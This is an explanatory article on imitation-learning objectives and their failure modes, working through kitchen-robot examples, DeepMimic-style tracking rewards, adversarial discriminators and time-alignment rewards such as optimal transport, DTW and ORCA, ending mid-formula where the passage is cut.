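# Learning reward signals from human demonstrations: imitation-based objectives and their failure modes

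## What is an imitation objective, and what is it made of?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot, a simulated character or a language model) learns a task from records of a person or another system doing it. Each record is called a demonstration, and the person or system is called the demonstrator. Many papers say "expert" instead, whether or not the demonstrator is especially good at the task. An imitation objective is any training target that scores the agent by how closely its behaviour matches the demonstrations.

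*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces imitation learning back to the late 1980s and gives "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for it. One of the first successes was ALVINN, a driving system built at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reports that ALVINN used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to turn small camera images into driving actions, and that it drove itself across North America. Few researchers say they work on imitation, but many more use it. *How common is imitation?*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, points out that object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

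### States, actions and returns

Suppose a robot has to carry a mug of tea from the kitchen counter to the table, and the floor is a grid of squares. The table is four squares to the right of the counter, and there is a puddle on the second square along the way.

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square the robot stands on. An *action* is what the robot does at one moment, which here is to step left, right, up or down, or stay put. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action from what it observes, and it may involve chance ("go right, nine times out of ten"). A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

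A *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a grid-world exercise in which the agent gets −1 on every square except the goal squares, which give 0. Under that rule, the four-step straight walk to the table has a return of −4, and a six-step walk round the puddle has a return of −6. Later rewards often count for less because the reward at step *t* is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.73, or about −3.44.

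Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return. In this kitchen, that policy would take the robot through the puddle.

### Why people demonstrate instead

The obvious fix is to add a penalty for wet squares. A penalty of 1 changes nothing, because the wet route still scores −5 and the dry route −6. A penalty of 3 is enough on this floor. But the reward must also account for spilled tea, the person standing at the stove and the cat, and each of these needs a weight set relative to all the others.

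*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made this argument about motorway driving. A driver trades off the distance to the car ahead, the curb and pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could write down the weights. They observed that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Showing someone how to drive is much easier than specifying the reward. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which particle accelerator operators recognise a "good" beam by an intuition built up over decades that nobody has expressed as a formula.

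Demonstrations can help even where a clear score exists, because they spare the agent a lot of blind exploration. Osa and colleagues cite AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go. Its developers first trained its network on human games. But a demonstration doesn't come with a score, so someone still has to decide what counts as being like it. That decision has three parts.

### Three choices inside every objective

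Say the person walks round the upper side of the puddle: right, up, right, right, down, right. A simple imitation objective for the robot is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\bigl(-d(\phi_t,\ \phi^{D}_t)\bigr)\right]$$

Here φ<sub>t</sub> is a quantity measured from the agent at time *t*, φ<sup>D</sup><sub>t</sub> is the same quantity measured from the demonstration, and *d* is the distance between the two. The expectation averages over randomness in the policy and the environment. The designer chooses the *target signal* (φ), the measure of distance or similarity (*d*), and the way to combine the comparisons over time (here, a discounted sum).

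Here the signal is the square the robot is on, the distance is the number of steps between two squares, and there is no discounting. A robot that arrives early waits at the table. Four possible routes score as follows.

| Robot's route | Imitation score | Tea arrives | Avoids the puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the person's | 0 | yes | yes |
| The person's, but stopping one square short | −1 | no | yes |
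| Round the lower side of the puddle | −6 | yes | yes |
| Straight through the puddle | −7 | yes | no |

The robot that never delivers the tea comes second. The arithmetic is correct, but the score measures only position.

**The target signal.** Suppose the designer records only whether the robot is on a wet square and whether it is at the table at each moment. The lower route now scores a perfect 0. But somebody had to know that puddles and tables mattered, and working that out is a good part of writing a reward. At the other extreme, Osa and colleagues note that the signal can be as raw as the pixels of an image. Nobody then has to pick out what matters, but irrelevant parts of the picture count along with the relevant ones.

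The choice of distance measure determines how the agent handles disagreement between demonstrators. Suppose three people carry tea past a puddle, two passing one square above it and one passing one square below. Squared error favours the mean of their positions, which is a third of a square above the centre of the puddle, so the robot goes through the water. Absolute error favours the median, which is the majority's path, but it doesn't always avoid the problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that absolute error takes the median of each coordinate separately, so it can produce a movement that no demonstrator made and that does not work.

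The same thing happens when the objective compares probability distributions. A common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on which distribution comes first. If the policy can have only one favoured path, one order makes it average over the demonstrators' alternatives and the other makes it settle on one of them. More generally, different measures of divergence lead to different learned policies, even from the same demonstrations (*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, 2019).

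**The addition over time.** The score in the table compares the robot and the person moment by moment and sums the results. If only the last moment counted, the walk through the puddle would tie with the exact copy. A third possibility is to drop the clock altogether and ask how often the agent does each thing in each place. That quantity is the *occupancy measure*, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write as

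$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

The value for state *s* and action *a* is the discounted number of times the policy π is expected to visit *s*, multiplied by the probability that it picks *a* there and by 1 − γ. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution.

Ho and Ermon set out two facts that make the occupancy measure useful. First, among policies that choose actions based only on the present state, each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one. Second, a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by ρ. An agent that matched the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly would therefore earn the demonstrator's expected return under *any* reward that depends on state and action, including the one nobody could write down.

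A near match only limits how much the two returns can differ. If no single reward is larger than *R* in size, the difference is at most 2*R*/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the normalised measures. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.99, a total variation distance of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 2, where the largest possible return is 100. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to justify its objective. The assurance also covers only what the state includes. If the state leaves out whether the tea has spilled, even a perfect match gives no assurance about spills.

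Matching only the states, without the actions, is weaker still. A robot that patrols a loop of squares clockwise spends as much time on each square as one that patrols it anticlockwise. Matching how often an agent visits each state therefore does not in general ensure that it behaves like the demonstrator, as *Learning from Observation* (2025) cautions.

### Four routes from one demonstration

Most methods train an agent from demonstrations in one of four ways, and the agent would learn something different from the walk around the puddle in each case.

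*Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning of the demonstrator's action from the demonstrator's observation. The robot learns "on this square, step up; on that one, step right". The target signal is the action and the distance is the prediction error. The sum runs over the squares the person visited, so training doesn't cover other squares where the robot might end up after a slip, and small slips can compound. Supervised fine-tuning applies behaviour cloning to language models, using written demonstrations. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is an answer that suggests a polite apology and a new date, and training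 makes the language model more likely to produce the tokens in that answer.

A *tracking reward* rewards the agent at each moment according to how close it is to the matching moment of the recording, as in the table. The robot learns from its own actions by reinforcement learning, so it finds out what happens after a slip. But it is still tied to one recording. If there is a chair on the upper path, the robot loses score for going round it. Abbeel and Ng made the same objection for driving, where the traffic differs every time. Copying the movement may not be enough even in a fixed setting. Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a robot arm learn to swing up a pendulum from a demonstration, and found that mimicking the motion alone was not adequate.

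In *adversarial imitation*, a learned classifier called the discriminator replaces the hand-picked distance. It is trained to distinguish the robot's pairs of square and step from the person's, and the robot earns reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the person's. Training alternates between the discriminator and the robot. Early on, the discriminator can identify the robot's pairs by their wet squares. Once the robot avoids those squares, the discriminator must use some other difference, which may be one that nobody cares about. Ho and Ermon's version compares occupancy measures, so the robot doesn't have to match a recording moment by moment.

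*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell framed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The robot might infer a penalty for wet squares from the walk round the puddle, then use it to plan a route across an unfamiliar floor with a chair on it. But it might equally infer that the person likes the upper side of the kitchen. One walk is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the central difficulty of IRL is how far more demonstrations or extra assumptions can resolve this ambiguity.

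### The measure, the person and the goal

Results in this field can show whether an agent matches the measure it was trained on, whether it behaves like the person, or whether it achieves what the person wanted. Papers do not always specify which of these they have tested.

Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, found that researchers evaluate each of these separately. For the measure, they use distances between trajectories and accuracy in predicting actions. For likeness to a person, some studies use questionnaires, or show people videos and ask whether a human or a machine is acting, but this is costly and has become less common. For the goal, researchers use success rates and task-specific counts such as traffic infractions. Gavenski and colleagues also warn of the problem in the table above, where a measure taken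 over the whole trajectory can score an agent that halts just before the goal higher than one that gets there another way.

The opposite failure is also possible. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks round an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it after the obstacle is gone. In the kitchen, a robot that cannot see water would walk round the same patch of floor every day, even after it had dried. The robot would match the measure perfectly and move just as the person did on the day of the recording, although the person would now walk straight across.

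Even a score that seems to measure success at the task can instead measure the agent against the demonstrator. A common score, usually called "performance", sets a random policy's return at 0 and the demonstrator's at 1. Gavenski and colleagues give an example in which a return of 100 counts as optimal, the random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 75. An agent that also gets 75 scores 1, though its return is 25 points below optimal. An agent that gets 150 scores 2, but may not have learned exactly what the demonstrator does.

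## How does distance from a recorded motion become a reward, and what does the average hide?

The tracking reward for the tea-carrying robot only counted squares on a floor. A backflip involves much more to compare, because every joint turns at its own speed while the whole body leaves the ground and lands. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) reduced that comparison to one number at each moment, and researchers who train humanoid robots still use very similar formulas.

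The main character is a simulated human figure that learns from motion-capture clips, which record an actor's movements. Each clip lasts from half a second to five seconds and contains poses but no forces. The policy picks a target angle for each joint thirty times a second, and simulated motors push the joints towards those angles. Reinforcement learning has to find targets that reproduce the motion without the figure falling over.

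Because the reward compares poses rather than commands, one clip can train different bodies. Peng and colleagues copied the joint rotations of a run onto a simulated Atlas robot, which is almost four times as heavy as the human figure. On a scale from 0 (the lowest possible return) to 1 (the highest), the human figure's running policy scored 0.013 when used in the Atlas body. A new policy trained in that body on the same clip scored 0.846.

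### Four exponentials

At each moment the imitation reward is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$r_t = 0.65\,r^{\text{pose}}_t + 0.1\,r^{\text{velocity}}_t + 0.15\,r^{\text{hands, feet}}_t + 0.1\,r^{\text{centre of mass}}_t$$

Every term has the form exp(−α Σ*e*²), where Σ*e*² sums the squared error *e* of each joint or limb the term covers, and α sets how quickly the term falls as the errors grow.

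| Term | What *e* measures | α | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | rotation of each joint, in radians | 2 | 0.65 |
| Velocity | turning speed of each joint, in radians per second | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hands and feet | position of each, in metres | 40 | 0.15 |
| Centre of mass | its position, in metres | 10 | 0.1 |

Suppose one hand is 10 cm from its place in the recording, and the other hand and both feet are exactly in place. The squared error is 0.01, multiplying it by α gives 0.4, and the term is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. If the hand is 30 cm off, the term falls to exp(−3.6), or 0.027. Moving the hand from 30 cm to a full metre away lowers the character's total reward by only another 0.004.

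Errors within a term compound because they add up before the exponential. If both hands and both feet are 10 cm off, their term drops to 0.20. Errors in different terms don't compound, so a character that earned nothing for its hands, feet and centre of mass could still collect up to 0.75 in every frame from its joint angles and velocities.

When the character has several clips to copy, Peng and colleagues score it against each one and keep the highest score. This avoids the problem in the puddle example, where averaging the three demonstrators sent the robot through the water. The method worked for a set of walks and turns, but with very different motions, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them.

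One reason to use an exponential is that it keeps the reward positive, as Cotton (2025) notes in *KinTwin*, a system that reproduces patients' movements in simulation. If the character only lost points for errors, each extra moment would lower its total, and the best policy might be to end the episode early by falling over at once.

### Ten frames, two rankings

The exponential also changes which of two imperfect runs ranks higher. For example, suppose two runs each have ten frames and a single joint, and the pose term's α is 2. One run is off by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) in every frame. The other is perfect in nine frames and off by 2 radians (about 115 degrees) in the tenth.

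| Run | Mean squared error (lower is better) | Mean reward, exp(−2*e*²) (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.4 in every frame | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Nine perfect frames, one off by 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Squared error ranks the steady run first, but the exponential reward ranks it second because the bad frame can lose at most one point out of ten. Even an error of 3 radians in that frame would leave the mean reward at 0.90.

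This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The exponential is a convex function of the squared error, and its curve flattens as the error grows. So among runs with the same mean squared error, the run with an equal error in every frame earns the lowest mean reward. Mean squared error and mean reward nearly agree only when all the errors are small, since exp(−α*e*²) is then close to 1 − α*e*².

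Averaging over more frames also dilutes a single large squared error. If both runs are extended to 30 frames, which is one second at DeepMimic's rate, and there is still only one bad frame, the mean squared error of the run containing it falls to 0.13, below the steady run's 0.16. Both averages then rank that run above the steady one.

Whether that preference is a mistake depends on the motion. A brief stumble in a long walk may matter less than a permanent stoop, but in a backflip, the few moments upside down matter most.

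### A backflip without the flip

Peng and colleagues tested two parts of their training method by removing them. The first starts each episode at a random moment in the clip, so the character sometimes begins in mid-air. The second, early termination, ends an episode when the torso or head touches the ground and gives zero reward for the remaining time.

| Training | Backflip | Sideflip | Spinkick | Walk |
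|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.791 | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.980 |
| Every episode starts at the same point | 0.730 | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.981 |
| No early termination | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.974 |

The backflip policy that always started from the same point reached 92% of the full method's score but never learned the flip. Peng and colleagues saw that the character instead did a small backward hop and stayed upright.

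A hopping character can easily reach a mean of 0.73, for example by scoring 0.9 in the two thirds of the frames spent crouching, taking off and standing up again, and 0.4 in the rest. The hop is also hard to improve on by trial and error, because a character that jumps higher but can't yet land will fall and receive less reward than one that barely leaves the ground. Starting some episodes in mid-air lets the character practise the landing first and experience the high-reward frames of the flip before it can reach them by itself. Most of these figures come from one training run each, although Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several.

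Without early termination, the character can fall over and then imitate the motion while lying on the ground. This still earns some reward because joint angles and joint speeds carry three quarters of the weight, and the character can bend its knees at the right moment without being upright. The average does reveal this failure, since the backflip score drops to 0.379. Training gets stuck because most of the character's early experience is of struggling on the floor, which teaches it little about flips. Removing early termination hardly affects walking.

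### Copying a throw, missing the target

A character can also copy a motion well and still fail at the task. Peng and colleagues gave the character a recorded baseball pitch and a target at varying positions 2.5 to 3.5 metres away. They trained one policy on the imitation reward, another on a reward for getting the ball to the target, and a third on both, weighted 0.7 for imitation and 0.3 for the task. They did the same with a spinkick, where the character had to strike a target with its foot. The figures are success rates over 100 trials.

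| Task | Imitation only | Both rewards | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball at a target | 5% | 75% | 93% |
| Kick a target | 19% | 99% | 55% |

The 5% is expected because the recorded pitch is the same wherever the target is. A perfect copy hits the target only if it happens to be in the ball's path. The character reached 93% by running to the target with the ball, which satisfied the task reward because that reward measured how near the ball came to the target.

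The recording therefore lowered the throwing policy's accuracy by 18 percentage points but made the character actually throw. In the kicking task, it also improved accuracy, from 55% to 99%, probably because a recorded kick already swings a foot through roughly the right region, so the character has much less searching to do to find a way to reach the target.

### Would plain squared error track better?

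One way to penalize gross errors more heavily is to drop the exponential. In KinTwin, Cotton subtracts the squared errors from a constant that keeps the reward generally positive. Cotton cites one earlier study for the claim that squared error produces more precise tracking than exponentials.

In *Advancing Monocular Video-Based Gait Analysis Using Motion Imitation with Physics-Based Simulation*, Smyrnakis, Karakostas and Cotton (2024) trained a simulated lower body to reproduce people's walking from video. Many of those people were children with cerebral palsy. The researchers compared squared error with a product of exponentials and concluded that squared error was better "by a small margin".

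Squared error did better than exponentials on six of the ten measures and worse on the other four. The typical hip error was 10.7 degrees with squared error and 11.1 with exponentials, while the typical knee error was 12.2 and 12.0. The quality of the input mattered far more than the choice between the two. When the policy received motion-capture data instead of body positions estimated from video, the hip error fell to 4.3 degrees.

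KinTwin tracks joint angles with an average error of 0.65 degrees. But it also has a more accurate body model and recordings from multiple cameras, so its precision is little evidence for the general claim that squared-error rewards produce more precise tracking.

### Making one large error count

Another remedy is to keep the exponential but end the episode as soon as the pose is too far from the recording. In the ten-frame example, suppose the limit is 1 radian and the bad frame comes fourth. The run now earns 3 points instead of 9, so its mean over the ten frames is 0.30, well below the steady run's 0.73.

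The size of the penalty depends on when the bad frame happens to occur. If it comes last, the run still earns 0.90. A character that would have recovered gets no credit for it, and someone has to choose the limit. Even so, the method seems to work. Peng (2025) reports in *MimicKit*, a software package for training such characters, that ending episodes on pose error generally improves accuracy substantially and makes results more consistent across training runs.

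Averaging across parts of the body can also hide a large error in one part, and multiplying the terms addresses this. In *OATH*, Sigurdson, Sriganesh and colleagues (2026) train a robot hand to pick up objects as a person did. Their reward is the product of five exponentials, one each for the object's position, the object's rotation, the hand's joint angles, the wrist's position and the wrist's rotation. The object-position factor is exp(−5*d*), with the distance *d* in metres. If the object ends up half a metre from where it should be, the reward can't exceed about 8% of its maximum, however well the empty hand copies the grasp. If the five terms were added with equal weights, the same error would lower the reward by less than a fifth of its maximum.

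Multiplying the factors gives a weak signal early in training. When all five factors are 0.3, the product is about 0.002. Doubling one of them adds only another 0.002, whereas it would add 0.06 to an equal-weighted sum. Multiplying also doesn't change how rewards are averaged over time, because the product is still the reward for a single frame. Sigurdson and colleagues therefore end episodes when the object is 15 cm out of place, and start them from random moments in the recording. Their policy recovers 58% of held-out recordings, and 54% of recordings with objects it never trained on. These results are for the full method, so the effect of multiplying alone is unknown.

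A designer can also score only the worst errors. In *FlashDexRetarget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), robot hands also copy how people handle objects. The object reward compares 128 points on an object's surface with their recorded positions and uses the mean of the three largest errors. Averaging over the whole surface would make a tilted pan look less tilted than it is, because points near the axis of the tilt hardly move.

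Lee and colleagues converted 90% of their test demonstrations into working robot motions, while an earlier method, CHORD, converted 46% and took about a hundred times as much computing time. Performance fell when they removed the surface-point reward, but they also removed the policy's view of those points, so the experiment doesn't show how much came from using the three worst errors instead of all 128. Using only the three worst errors also means that one badly recorded point can dominate the reward. This risk is smaller for a rigid object, whose points all move together, than for a human body with a misplaced marker on one wrist.

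### How wide should the exponential be?

Robotics papers often write the exponential as exp(−*e*²/σ²), where σ is the *width*, the error at which the term falls to 0.37. DeepMimic's α of 40 for hands and feet corresponds to a width of about 16 cm. *BeyondMimic* (2025), a recipe for training humanoid robots, uses wider curves. *PHUMA* (2025) lists its widths as 30 cm for position and 0.4 radians for rotation.

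| Position error | Width 16 cm | Width 30 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 30 cm | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 60 cm | less than 0.001 | 0.02 |

A narrow reward curve encourages precision near the target but gives almost no guidance far from it, so a hand that moves from 60 cm away to 50 cm away earns almost no extra reward. A wide curve still guides the hand at 30 cm but does little to correct the last 10 cm.

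BeyondMimic also averages the squared errors over the tracked body parts before applying the exponential, whereas DeepMimic adds them. Suppose the robot has ten tracked parts, and one hand is 30 cm off while the other nine parts are in position. The mean squared error is 0.009, and the position term is 0.90. Ten parts that were each 9.5 cm off would earn the same reward. DeepMimic's formula would reduce the position term to 0.03 for the one misplaced hand.

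*QTOP* (2026) still largely follows this recipe for a Unitree G1 humanoid and leaves the reward design unchanged. *MimicAll* (2026) uses the same two widths for a single controller that works across several different humanoids. QTOP tracks the recording for ten seconds (500 steps), so a complete failure lasting half a second would reduce the undiscounted tracking reward by at most 5%, as long as the robot recovered and the episode continued.

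*HuMBLE* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty to the exponential so that the reward keeps falling as large deviations grow. It also rescales the errors for each motion, so that one setting can work for a varied collection of motions. How much such a penalty changes the ranking depends on its weight. In the ten-frame example, subtracting *c* times the squared error from each frame's reward ranks the steady run ahead again only if *c* is above about 0.72.

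Researchers disagree about how much tuning these numbers need. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, trained a DeepMimic character with six combinations of weights and α values. Three worked well, one gave jittery motion, one learned slowly, and one did badly on every measure. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to its settings. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, trained a virtual rat on recordings of real rats and found that changing the scales and weights tenfold in either direction made tracking only slightly worse.

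The two results are compatible because the changes differed in size. All three good settings for the human figure kept every α within a factor of five of the default. Each of the other three changed at least one α by a factor of forty or more, and the worst changed one a thousandfold. A designer seems to need roughly the right order of magnitude, and finding it for a new body or motion can still take several attempts. Dropping terms altogether is riskier. The rat tracked less accurately when Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed parts of its reward.

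### Learning how to weigh the errors

Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues propose replacing the hand-set formula with a learned one, which they call an adversarial differential discriminator (ADD). At each moment, the method lists the differences between the character and the matching frame of the recording: the position and rotation of the pelvis, the positions and rotations of the joints, and all their velocities. A discriminator *D* takes this list, Δ, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

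The discriminator trains on two kinds of example. The character's own lists of differences serve as negative examples. The only positive example is a list of zeros, which is what perfect tracking would produce. Training maximises

$$\log D(0)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\bigl(1-D(\Delta)\bigr)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla D(\Delta)\rVert^2\right]$$

and the character receives the reward −log(1 − *D*(Δ)). An output of 0.5 is worth 0.69, and an output of 0.9 is worth 2.3.

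Once the character's elbows match the recording, elbow errors no longer help the discriminator tell the character's frames from perfect ones. The discriminator then relies on the remaining errors, so the reward shifts towards the hard parts of the motion. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues demonstrated this shift by training a network to fit a curve that oscillates faster and faster towards one end. As the network learned the easy end, the discriminator gave increasing weight to points at the hard end.

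The last term of the formula penalizes steep slopes in the discriminator's output. Without it, the discriminator can learn a spike that outputs 1 for a perfect match and 0 for everything else. That would be an exponential of zero width, and the reward wouldn't show the character whether an imperfect match was improving. In experiments without the penalty, tracking errors were much higher and policies often failed to learn. The designer therefore still sets one number by hand, the penalty's weight λ, which was 1 for most motions and 0.1 for a climbing clip.

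MimicKit compares ADD with DeepMimic on eleven motions, with five training runs for each. It measures position error, averaged over joints and time.

| Motion | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 1.3 cm | 16.5 cm |
| Walk | 0.9 cm | 0.9 cm |
| Roll | 11.5 cm | 15.2 cm |
| Sideflip | 13.8 cm | 14.5 cm |
| Backflip | 11.1 cm | 6.2 cm |
| Spinkick | 7.8 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Cartwheel | 14.4 cm | 1.7 cm |

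ADD and DeepMimic each have the lower position error on five of the eleven motions, and they tie on walking. ADD has the lower joint speed error on nine, which indicates smoother movement. Its clearest advantage is consistency across training runs. On the cartwheel, the standard deviation of the error between runs was 15.3 cm for DeepMimic and below 0.1 cm for ADD. ADD took about nine hours to train per motion, compared with six and a half for DeepMimic.

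These are the same figures that Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues published, and Peng is an author of both papers, so MimicKit is not an independent replication. Peng also recommends ending episodes on pose error in normal use, but neither method was run that way here. With that setting on, DeepMimic's bad cartwheel runs might well disappear.

The largest difference was on a parkour clip, which only the original paper includes. The DeepMimic character tripped at the boxes and then ran in place, with an average error of 22.3 cm. The ADD character cleared the obstacles, with an error of 3.0 cm.

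But ADD has failures of the same kind. Its sideflip policy stands on the ground without completing the flip, and its roll policy lies down and gets up again. ADD learns how to weigh the errors within a frame, but the return still adds up the frames, so a policy can miss a few moments and lose little reward. ADD has a different weakness in running. The pelvis position makes up only three of the many numbers the discriminator weighs, and Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues suspect that the slope penalty stops it from giving those three enough weight.

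### Averages in the test results

The sideflip row of that table also shows that evaluating a character by its average error can miss a failure to flip. A character that never flips has an average error of only 14.5 cm, so DeepMimic's 13.8 cm doesn't by itself show whether its character flipped.

Some researchers therefore report whether tracking failed at any single moment. *Towards Adaptable Humanoid Control via Adaptive Motion Tracking* (2025) counts an episode as a failure if the body's parts are, on average, more than a metre off at any keyframe. It also reports the error averaged over every step. *HumanTracker* (2026) instead uses a test set of about 153 hours of recorded motion and a score designed to agree with human judgement.

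A method's measured success rate can depend heavily on the success rule. Lee and colleagues point out that a common rule for two-handed tasks averages the position error over the objects in both hands, with a limit of 10 cm. If one object barely moves in the recording and stays where it should, the other can be 18 cm off and the attempt still passes. With one of the robot hands, CHORD succeeded on 46% of demonstrations under that rule, but on only 2% under a rule that checks each object separately with a limit of 3 cm. The tighter limit accounts for some of the fall. The same change of rule lowered FlashDexRetarget's success rate only from 90% to 86%.

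## What happens when the agent and the demonstrator move at different speeds?

A tracking reward compares the agent with the demonstrator at the same point in time, so the agent also has to keep the demonstrator's pace. This causes trouble if the demonstrator paused or if the robot is slower than a person.

Suppose a robot has to go to the cupboard for a mug (A), to the kettle to fill it (B) and then to the table (C). In a five-frame recording of a person doing this task, the person hesitates at the cupboard, so the frames show A, A, A, B, C. The robot gets a point for each frame in which it is where the person is.

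| Robot's run | Points | Tea arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B, C | 5 | yes |
| A, A, A, A, A | 3 | no |
| A, B, C, C, C | 2 | yes |

The robot that never leaves the cupboard beats the one that makes the tea without hesitating.

Behaviour cloning has a similar problem when demonstrators move at different speeds. *SURE* (2026), a method for training robots on demonstrations, gives the example of one person who reaches for an object slowly and closes the gripper fast, and another who does both at an even speed. A frame-by-frame error counts the difference in timing as a disagreement, although both people did the same thing.

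In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a counterexample to each of three common ways to relax the requirement that the agent match the demonstrator's timing. They then proposed their own reward.

### Optimal transport ignores order

Optimal transport treats each run as a set of equal weights, one per frame, and finds the cheapest way to move the agent's weights onto the demonstrator's. If *d* is the distance between two frames and μ<sub>t,j</sub> is the weight moved from the agent's frame *t* to the demonstrator's frame *j*, it minimises

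$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mu_{t,j}\,d(o_t,\ o^{D}_j)$$

where every agent frame sends out a weight of 1/*T* and every demonstration frame receives 1/*J*. The agent's reward at moment *t* is minus the cost of moving that frame's weight.

Suppose the recording visits A, B and C in that order, but the robot visits C, B and A. The weight at each location is matched to the same location in the recording, so the total cost is zero, the same as for the correct order. But the robot fails to make tea because it goes to the table (C) first and the cupboard (A) last.

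Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, had already pointed out that this reward ignores order. They also noted that the optimal way to move the weights depends on the whole run, so the same action in the same state can earn different rewards depending on what the robot does later.

One partial fix is to compare pairs of consecutive frames, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in its survey of these methods. The step from A to B then differs from the step from B to A, so a reversed run no longer gets the same score as the original. But a robot that returns to its dock after each errand makes the same set of steps whichever errand it runs first, so both orders still get the same score.

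### Dynamic time warping lets the agent stall

Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two sequences in order but lets a frame in either one match several frames in the other. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025) lists its three rules: the alignment starts with both first frames and ends with both last frames, never goes backwards, and skips no frame. DTW picks the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched frames. If any two different places are a distance of 1 apart, the run C, B, A has a total distance of 2 under DTW, because its first and last frames are in the wrong place.

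The problem is that the objective doesn't penalize waiting. If the cupboard is on square 0, the kettle on square 1 and the table on square 5, the recording still has three frames, but the robot has six moments and can move only one square at a time. If it walks straight to the table, it passes over squares 2, 3 and 4, which are 1, 2 and 1 squares from the nearer of the kettle and the table, so its total penalty is 4.

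A robot that stops at the kettle and stays there adds nothing to its DTW distance until the last moment, when DTW has to pair its position with the table, four squares away. Its total is also 4. If the table were one square further away and the robot had one more moment to get there, the total would be 6 for walking and 5 for staying.

### TemporalOT can rank an unfinished run higher

Fu and colleagues kept optimal transport but added a mask, so that a frame can only be matched with frames at nearly the same time in the recording. Their method, TemporalOT, also averages the distance over three consecutive frames to reduce noise. They tested it on nine tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening doors and pressing buttons. With two demonstrations per task and five training runs, the average success rate was 61%, compared with 36% for the better of two versions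 of ordinary optimal transport.

The mask assumes the robot and the demonstrator move at similar speeds. Fu and colleagues tested this by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame of the demonstration. Success on the basketball task fell from 94% at normal speed to 92%, 77% and 44%, respectively. Some of that drop may come from lost information, since the faster recordings have fewer frames.

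In the kitchen example, Huey and colleagues' version of TemporalOT stretches the mask to fit the longer run. At its narrowest, the mask matches the robot's first two moments with the cupboard, the next two with the kettle and the last two with the table. A robot that walks straight to the table is on squares 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances are 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0, a total of 5. A robot that waits for one moment at the cupboard is on squares 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its distances are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1. Its total is 4, so it gets the better score even though it never reaches the table.

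### Ordered coverage

Huey and colleagues' own reward, ordered coverage alignment (ORCA), measures how fully the robot has been through all the frames of the recording in the right order. It first turns distance into a match probability,

$$P_{t,j}=\exp\bigl(-\lambda\, d(o_t,\ o^{D}_j)\bigr)$$

where λ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The coverage *C*<sub>t,j</sub> is the probability that, by moment *t*, the robot has matched frames 1 to *j* in order:

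$$C_{t,j}=\max\{\,C_{t-1,j},\ \ C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\,\}$$

For the first frame of the recording, coverage is simply the best match so far. The maximum means that the robot keeps credit for what it has already done. The product means that it gets little credit for the kettle if it hasn't been to the cupboard. The reward is

$$r_t=C_{t,J-1}\,P_{t,J}$$

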